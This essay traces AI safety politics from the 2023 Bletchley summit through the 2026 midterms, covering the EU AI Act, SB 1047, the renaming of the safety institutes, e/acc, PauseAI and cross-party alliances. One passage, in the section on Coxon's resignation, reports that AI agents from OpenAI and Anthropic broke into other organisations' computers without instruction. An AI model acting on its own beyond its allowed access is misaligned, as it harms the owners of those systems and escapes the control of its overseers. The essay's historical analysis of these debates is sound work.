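*28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that the signatories included the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* places a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of unusually powerful AI, and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit misuse and problems of control. It warns of catastrophic harm without using the word "extinction", and also mentions human rights, fairness and bias. Everyone could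 find something to agree with in the declaration, which was not binding.

On the second day, a smaller group went further and backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not listed.

Sunak and Harris both announced AI safety institutes, since renamed, to do such testing. Britain's grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, while the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency best known for measurement. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested the leading models at a company's invitation. The institutes gave this work public money and official standing, though they still relied on companies for access. Their remit also went beyond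 extinction, and the British institute planned to study harm to society as well as loss of control.

### "A missed opportunity"

More than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak two days before it began. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists Amnesty International among the signatories.

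The letter's signatories made two complaints, which Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarises. The first was that the summit focused too much on speculative risks when AI was already harming people "in the here and now", for example when an algorithm fired them. The second was that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, quotes the letter's objection that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules.

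The complaint about the summit's guest list could be right even if the complaint about its agenda were wrong, and vice versa. Sunak could have invited trade unionists to discuss superintelligence, or only executives to discuss biased hiring. The complaint about the guest list seems stronger. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* notes that the government limited the summit to 100 guests because the venue was small, but the government still had to choose which 100 to invite. A warehouse worker could have told the other guests whether workers are able to refuse an unsafe order from a machine, which bears on human control as well as working conditions.

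Harris seemed to agree with the critics. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She announced the American safety institute in the same speech.

### An executive order and a European law

President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the day of the civil-society letter. It required developers to report their plans and safety-test results to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly five times the estimated number for GPT-4. The aim was to catch dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, before they spread.

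The same order told agencies to stop algorithms from discriminating against tenants, benefit claimants and applicants for jobs with federal contractors. It also dealt with privacy, fraud and workplace surveillance. Joy Buolamwini, who had measured the errors of face-classification software, called the order quite comprehensive. Critics worried about enforcement and thought the order focused more on uses of AI than on the data and development behind them, but they did not generally accuse it of neglecting present harms.

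The EU AI Act also came to cover both concerns. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few politicians were thinking about superintelligence. The proposal banned some practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on AI used for hiring, credit, policing and other sensitive purposes. After ChatGPT's release, the negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, which they agreed on in December 2023. Developers of the most powerful models, defined partly by the use of more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The final law's preamble includes problems of control among these risks, in wording very close to the Bletchley Declaration's.

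If an employer uses a large language model to rank job applicants, the Act could impose two duties, neither of which replaces the other. The company that trained the model might have to test it for dangerous abilities, and the firm that turned it into hiring software would have to check its data for bias.

### What extinction displaced

People who think extinction risk overshadowed societal harms in 2023 can cite the Bletchley agenda, where loss of control had its own round table and a range of social harms were grouped into another. They can also cite the word "safety" in the names of the new institutes, and the contrast between Hinton's reception and Gebru's dismissal. Whittaker, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji all said that year that the focus on extinction was drawing attention or resources away from harms that regulators could already address.

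The laws, however, focused more on AI's present harms. Most of the EU's AI Act concerns the use of AI on people now, and Biden's executive order had separate sections on civil rights and work. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms and serve the public interest.

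Extinction risk seems to have gained most ground in speeches, summits and new institutions, while legislation continued to address societal harms. This does not quite refute the distraction argument. The European rules on hiring software were already in the draft before the alarm began, and the White House had published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, so these measures show only that the alarm did not undo earlier work. It is much harder to know whether lawmakers would have done more about present harms without the alarm. They might have done less, because concern about extinction helped bring AI to their attention.

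### The first organised backlash

A third group wanted governments to worry about neither extinction risk nor AI's societal harms. Effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), whose name plays on effective altruism, began on social media in 2022. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified its best-known advocate, who used the name Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon and his allies thought the growth of intelligence was a natural process that people should speed up, and that attempts to control it would concentrate power in a few hands. They called their opponents "doomers" and "decels" and argued, much as Yudkowsky had in 1997, that delay leads to deaths.

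The investor Marc Andreessen gave this outlook money and publicity. In June 2023 he argued that AI, like a toaster, is not alive and so would not want to kill anyone. This does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which assumes only that a machine has a goal and can plan. In October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which compares preventable deaths caused by slower AI development to murder. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, although Yudkowsky and Gebru did not see themselves as allies. Andreessen's firm had invested heavily in technology start-ups, so he too had a commercial interest in how people talked about AI.

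A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors who voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, many expecting to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The episode suited the accelerationists. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' effective altruism, which he called a religion.

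The known facts only partly support the reading that people who feared AI had tried to stop a successful company and lost. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. Whatever the directors' motives, the affair weakened effective altruism at OpenAI. Toner and McCauley left the board, and their departure ended the kind of influence that Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

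## How "AI safety" changed its meaning and lost official favour, 2015–2026

In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States both named their new testing bodies AI safety institutes. By June 2025 both countries had removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Governments had become more interested in growth and in competing with China, and the word had also become harder to defend because people had used it to mean different things for ten years.

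### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

In 2001 Yudkowsky called the subject "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that helps people and does not harm them. Some people misread it as a machine that would be your friend, and others as one that obeys orders. Around 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, looked for a replacement in *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*. He thought the old name sounded whimsical and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. One commenter, who discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government, said he could never use the term there without undermining his points.

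Every alternative had a drawback. "Ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical, "AGI control" might make people think of slave-owners, and nobody would believe in "high-assurance AGI". Muehlhauser disliked "AGI safety" least, and would say "AI safety" to people who did not know the term AGI. He noted that people like being safe and that governments like to say they fund safety.

Yudkowsky objected that most of MIRI's supporters loved technology and associated the word "safety" with opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified food who wanted endless spending on tiny risks. Muehlhauser answered that he had never seen anyone react this way to "AI safety" and that MIRI needed brilliant researchers more than it needed to please technology enthusiasts, and for about ten years he seemed to be right.

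David Krueger, a long-standing member of the extinction strand, argues in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the movement adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on extinction respectable, by widening the term to include problems such as self-driving cars crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot. The discussion at MIRI supports his point about respectability. But Muehlhauser only wanted a better name for the same subject, so the researchers who took up the name may have done more to widen its meaning than the people who chose it.

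Torres, who is hostile to the enterprise, agrees with Krueger that AI safety began as a branch of the study of existential risk. The movement to prevent extinction therefore has a fair claim to have built the field. But the phrase "AI safety" was already in use when MIRI was looking for a name. Muehlhauser wrote that AI safety researchers regularly discussed topics such as "safe reinforcement learning" without upsetting people doing ordinary AI research.

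### The price of respectability

The broad name "AI safety" attracted people who did not share the fear of human extinction behind it. Krueger saw this at Britain's AI Safety Institute, where he and Yarin Gal were the first research directors. Gal described his field as AI safety but not existential safety.

The meaning widened again when companies began to sell chatbots, partly because of a method that came from the extinction strand. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published a way to train AI on human judgements. People compare pairs of the AI's answers, a separate program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the AI is then trained to give answers that this program scores highly. The method offered a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down exactly, but it also turned out to be good at making chatbots polite. If the people comparing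 answers mark down racist jokes and instructions for making bombs, the chatbot produces fewer of both.

Companies used the word "safety" for all of this, and also for the filters that block unwanted questions and answers. A customer who asked a chatbot a harmless question and got a refusal could easily think "AI safety" meant making chatbots overcautious.

People who used "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction looked for narrower names, such as "alignment". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in Stuart Russell's November 2014 essay. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk.

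But the meaning of "alignment" also became less clear. In its research plan of December 2014, MIRI called a machine aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In its plan of July 2016, MIRI used the word to mean aligned with the interests of the machine's operators. A weapon that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be aligned in the second sense but not in the first. Companies later applied the word to making chatbots more helpful. Krueger recently heard a researcher say, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

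Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) promoted another name, "AI existential safety". Critch used it to mean preventing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He thought "AI safety" should cover risks of every size, so he accepted its broader meaning.

The last attempt at a new name was "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Yudkowsky and others began to use. The glossary *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* describes the term as facetious, but a 2023 post on MIRI's website used it in its first sentence. No company could plausibly apply the term to a filter for swear words. However, nobody could use it in a letter to a minister either, which had also been the problem with "Friendly AI".

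### A definition that covers every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want to keep the broad meaning of "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* they define it as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They expect that many AI safety researchers would agree with this definition, but find two habits in the field that conflict with it.

One habit is to treat only catastrophes from future systems as the real subject, so that bias or invasion of privacy counts as marginal. The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in machines such as aircraft, estimates how likely they are and reduces them. This habit leaves out research that does not use engineers' methods, including most of the theory behind the fear of extinction. Four examples show how the definitions differ:

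| Project | Any work to prevent harm | Only future catastrophes | Only engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a self-driving car's cameras work in fog | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Testing hiring software for prejudice | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Arguing that most goals give a machine reason to seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Asking whether a county has the right to let software score defendants | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

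Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains why the research belongs together and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that the broad definition does better on both. Most technical work on safety uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. If the definition covered only catastrophes, two teams could run the same experiment and only the one that mentioned superintelligence would be doing AI safety.

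They conclude that researchers who study societal harms and those who study catastrophes should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that governments seeking advice on AI safety should consult both groups. They also say funders should stop expecting applicants to mention existential risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the combined field to rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank first, but someone who accepts even Carlsmith's original 5 per cent estimate would probably rank it first by a wide margin. The weakness of the proposal is that the two sides would then resume their old quarrel inside a single field, although they would at least have to defend their estimates to each other.

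Some researchers on societal harms might also decline the invitation. The definition leaves out questions about who should have power over whom, as the last row of the table suggests and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say. Those questions are a large part of research on societal harms.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio leads, is the official document closest to their broad definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites the first full edition, from January 2025, as an example of "AI safety" used as an umbrella term, because it covers deliberate misuse such as hacking and disinformation. That edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

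The February 2026 edition is narrower, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, and none of those four subjects has its own section any more. It still covers fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems, jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions, as well as weapons and loss of control. That is much broader than the extinction strand's original subject, but the sections that were dropped mostly covered the other strand's subjects.

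### California's SB 1047

By 2024 legislators were also using "safety" in different senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which counts discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a model that refused to help design a virus might still rate Black tenants as less reliable than white ones.

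Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled.

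*SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account on the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the bill's three sponsors as the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction; a youth group called Encode Justice; and a progressive organisation concerned with economic inequality. The progressive organisation wanted a public computing centre for academics and others who could not afford their own, and the bill included one.

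| | Supported the bill | Opposed the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and academics | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, academics from several Californian universities |
| Companies and investors | Elon Musk, employees of leading AI companies, Anthropic (cautiously, after amendments) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Y Combinator, Andreessen's investment firm |
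| Politics and civil society | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Encode Justice | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, the California Chamber of Commerce |

The actors mainly feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs, and some reportedly dismissed the danger of catastrophe, but they still backed the bill. In 2021, Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, where people support one policy for different reasons.

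Opponents of SB 1047 borrowed the distraction argument. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring discrimination, misinformation and other demonstrable harms. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) used her letter in its campaign against the bill. An industry coalition called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

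An article in The Nation (2024) conceded that the bill did not focus on the other harms, but argued that California and Congress should deal with those too. This seems right, since a bill that addresses one harm can be worth passing even if it leaves others alone. Lofgren may well have wanted laws on discrimination, but a business lobby that quotes her to defeat one bill doesn't have to support another. A separate California bill against discrimination by automated software, AB 2930, failed the same summer.

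Other objections had more to do with the bill itself. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports fears that it would damage open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and the bill's shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's direct control. But the developer might still have been held responsible for what other people did with a model it had released.

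The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He added that it did not account for whether a system was deployed "in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

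Researchers on societal harms usually ask these questions, and the European law on AI addresses them too. Newsom described the other AI bills he had received that year, on matters such as deepfakes, privacy and jobs, as guided by "accountability, fairness, and transparency", the three words in FAccT's name. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous month, so that September California enacted laws on known harms but not the bill on catastrophe.

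It is unclear whether the argument about known harms persuaded Newsom. The Astral Codex Ten account points to lobbying by his wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, and claims that nobody really wanted a stricter bill for small models. That account comes from the losing side and offers no proof of his motives. But a veto message is better evidence of which reasons a governor thinks will sound good in public than of his actual reasons. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

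### "Safety" becomes a partisan word

In February 2024 Google's image generator drew America's founding fathers as Black and put people of colour in Nazi uniforms. The images were an unintended result of Google's attempt to make the program show a wider range of people. For many conservatives, the episode became the standard example of what happens when companies try to make AI "responsible".

In July 2024 the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order covered both dangerous models and discrimination, which had made it a rare success for both strands in 2023. Opponents could now reject the two causes together by repealing it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

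Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, spoke in Paris at the successor to the Bletchley summit, which the French had renamed the AI Action Summit. He told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He mentioned the image of a Black George Washington and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules are meant to protect the company. Gebru, who agrees with Vance on little else, has made essentially the same complaint about regulatory capture.

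Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction a decade earlier, warning that technology enthusiasts would hear the word as an opponent's demand for endless precautions.

About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had focused too little on the risks of powerful AI. Unions and campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley because they thought it focused too much on those risks.

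Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology companies have deliberately confused safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says the confusion was easy to create because racial and sexual bias were among the first things developers tried to fix in chatbots. He is not sure how well the tactic has worked. He also notes that later studies found chatbots biased against conservatives, which ought to have made bias a concern for both parties.

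### New names for the institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Researchers often use "security" for protection against people who mean harm, and "safety" for harm that nobody intended. On that distinction, the new name doesn't cover a machine that escapes control through its makers' mistakes, which is what people worried about extinction fear most. The institute nevertheless went on studying loss of control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment. The government had, however, explicitly ruled out work on bias.

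Both strands lost more official favour in the United States. In March 2025 the agency that housed the American institute removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its terms of cooperation with partner scientists, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

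India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The organisers based the programme on "people, planet and progress", and only one of the seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, social inclusion, science, economic development and access to computing power. Extinction had a much smaller place than at Bletchley, where one of the four round tables on risk was about loss of control. The summit gave more room to inequality between countries, which researchers on societal harms care about, but focused more on spreading AI's benefits than on restraining the companies that make it.

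### Which meaning displaced which

The claim that societal harms overshadowed extinction is strongest for the everyday meaning of "AI safety" after ChatGPT's release. The phrase came from people who feared human extinction, but by 2024 many customers and politicians associated it with what a chatbot would refuse to say. As a result, anyone who wanted Republicans to worry about superintelligence first had to explain that the goal was not to censor them.

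But the movement to prevent extinction had chosen the broad name itself and benefited from it, partly by attracting researchers who would never have joined a campaign against human extinction. A narrower name probably would not have prevented the backlash either. SB 1047 contained no rules about bias or offensive speech, but Andreessen's firm, Meta and Google opposed it anyway. Opponents of regulation found the word "woke" useful, though they also had commercial reasons to object.

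Among researchers and inside AI companies, by contrast, AI safety has mostly gained ground over AI ethics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and finds that safety's share of the papers at ten leading conferences rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. The exact figures depend on how the two fields are defined, because a language model sorted each paper into a single category under a scheme that counted discrimination as ethics. The companies' own safety policies are stronger evidence, because most set out when a developer must act if a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control, but set no such requirement for racial discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere.

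Governments that dropped the word "safety" kept testing whether models could help hackers and people who want to build biological weapons. This danger was marginal in both Yudkowsky's and Gebru's arguments, but it is easy to treat as a matter of national security, and a minister can take it seriously without believing in superintelligence or mentioning race.

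## Popular campaigns and new alliances, 2025–2026

For most of its history, the movement to prevent extinction from AI tried to persuade a few well-placed people, such as AI researchers, company founders, donors and officials. By 2025 this had led to testing institutes and voluntary safety policies, but nothing that would stop a company from building superintelligence, and governments were dropping even the word "safety". Part of the movement turned to the public instead. Many people were already angry about AI's effects on jobs, children or electricity bills, but had hardly thought about extinction.

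### Looking for ordinary supporters

The movement had avoided publicity because many members feared it would start a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the subculture). They had some evidence for this, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But by the 2020s AI companies were racing anyway, and the movement had few allies outside its own circles. In a survey in about 2024, 17 prominent safety experts described the mistakes they thought the movement was making. Their biggest complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

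Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a treaty that would halt work on the most powerful AI systems until people know how to make them safe. The group holds legal protests and encourages its members to lobby politicians. Stop AI, founded in 2024, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them.

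The protests have drawn small crowds. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, to Anthropic's office. One of their demands was that the heads of AI companies commit to a pause if everyone else does too. That condition is sensible if you think a company that stops alone achieves nothing, but it makes the demand hard to turn into a slogan.

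Yudkowsky and Soares reached many more people with their book, which became a bestseller in September 2025. Their institute, MIRI, was by then putting much of its effort into public outreach. Soares went on a book tour and spoke at the March protest. In February, he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

Other campaigners went to people who already had an audience. Akshyae Singh co-founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He thinks the danger is easy to explain to his parents, and that experts make it sound harder than it is. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has sponsored videos by established YouTubers. The investor Marc Andreessen calls such efforts "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Viewers should know who paid for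 a video, but Andreessen also pays to influence the public, through a political fund that opposes most regulation of AI.

### The vote on state AI laws

The first big alliance formed to block a clause that Republicans in the House of Representatives put in a budget bill in May 2025. The clause would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account that draws on Politico's reporting, says large technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

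The clause's opponents had different reasons for opposing it. People worried about extinction wanted California and New York to be free to regulate the largest models. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and fake sexual images, and researchers on societal harms wanted to keep state rules against biased software. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove the clause, was defending a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Many Republican governors disliked federal interference in general.

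The vote count overstates the alliance's strength, because even Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. The allies had also agreed only on who may make rules, but not on any particular rule. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This went much further than the pause letter the institute had organised two years earlier. Hinton and Bengio signed, and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) lists some of the more unexpected signatories, including Meghan Markle, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and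 the Pope's adviser on AI.

The condition about public support was new. In 2023 Gebru and her colleagues had objected that the pause letter left decisions to experts and policymakers. The new statement would give the public a veto. It also let people sign for different reasons, since its introduction mentioned lost work, liberty and dignity as well as extinction. But it did not explain how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it, or who would enforce a ban. It also covered only future systems, so it would not have addressed existing harms such as chatbots encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

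### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. They reportedly found the home addresses of other AI executives in his backpack. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over a couple of years. Within two days, police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the house. They reportedly had no connection with him.

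PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Others in the movement also condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media cheered it.

Threats and violent language had caused trouble for the movement before. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he was no longer a member. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the proper response to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He later said he regretted the words.

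Critics can reasonably ask whether telling people that everyone is about to die invites violence. The extinction argument gives violence little support, because burning one man's house wouldn't remove his competitors' reasons to continue, and attacks would destroy the public goodwill that a treaty needs. But a frightened young man may not think that far. Transformer points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, although few climate campaigners tell their supporters that all of humanity may be dead in ten years.

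### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

During the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. The news made far less of an impression than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. In an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hacks are in the news every day and that these had done no known harm to ordinary people. An insider who said that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone was much easier to grasp.

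Similar warnings had faded. Narayanan and Kapoor think this one spread because people in the safety community were already anxious and eager to talk to journalists. The community backed Coxon so unanimously that outsiders suspected a coordinated campaign, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe there was one. Many people were also hearing for the first time that executives who thought AI might kill everyone were building it anyway.

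Coxon had accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

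Agreement among executives does little to bring about a slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. The companies may all prefer a general slowdown, but none wants to go first. A government could solve this by making the same rule for all of them. But within two days Trump had rejected new guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said a moratorium would let China win.

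### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute had been preparing an alliance for months. In March it issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting people's liberty and holding companies accountable for what their technology does. On 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned, the institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for a "Pro-Human Assembly". WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two men spoke there one after the other.

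Sanders warned that AI could become smarter than humans and escape their control. He promised a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence, and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. He complained that profit-seeking executives were making the decisions while the public had almost no say. Bannon agreed that the executives did not deserve trust, but said "We're not doomers". He wanted to stop any exchange of chips or knowledge with China and to send home Chinese nationals in American laboratories.

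The two men could share a stage because they had the same opponents, but their remedies conflict. A worldwide ban on superintelligence needs China's cooperation, which Bannon's plan would make harder to get. His plan would also sort researchers by nationality, which most people who study discrimination would find appalling. A declaration about keeping humans in charge does not settle which of these policies to adopt.

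Even so, the assembly made it easier for politicians to speak up. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Later that month the United States and China began a dialogue about AI, but it fell far short of the treaty Sanders wanted.

### Gebru's reply

That autumn, Timnit Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", for her work on the harms and hype of AI. In *Wired* and in interviews, she disputed the claims that had followed Coxon's resignation. She told Democracy Now! on 1 October that Amodei, Altman and Musk should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were instead marketing them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent".

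Two days before the interview, six technology companies had signed an accord with Trump at the White House, a recent example of the self-regulation she complains about. It covered internal controls and outside auditors. The accord followed three weeks of warnings about the end of humanity, but it was voluntary, could not be enforced in court, and gave the companies no new legal duties.

This supports her claim about what the companies want. It is weaker evidence about what Coxon wants, since he and most of the campaigners asked for binding rules and were as disappointed by the accord as she was. Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between the two, arguing that the warnings are sincere but wrong. They complain that the debate treats the people giving the warnings as geniuses who must be either benevolent or evil.

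### The midterm elections

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and many of them had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. ynet counts 659 Democratic advertisements that mentioned data centres, up from none between 2020 and 2024.

People in ten states also voted directly on data centres. They backed new restrictions or rejected new buildings in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning and permits.

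The votes are little evidence of concern about extinction, because campaigners had talked mostly about noise, the environment and electricity bills. Moving a data center to the next state would satisfy someone worried about her electricity bill, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, because the company would train the same model there. The Center for AI Safety makes this point itself, although it would benefit from claiming the votes as support for its cause. It adds that companies can also improve AI with better methods, without using more computers.

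Polls about AI more generally are suggestive but hard to interpret. In one, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, and the question did not separate fear of AI from dislike of data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a per cent of people name AI, or computers in general, as the country's most important problem. The two findings can both be true, because people often say AI worries them when asked about it, but few bring it up on their own.

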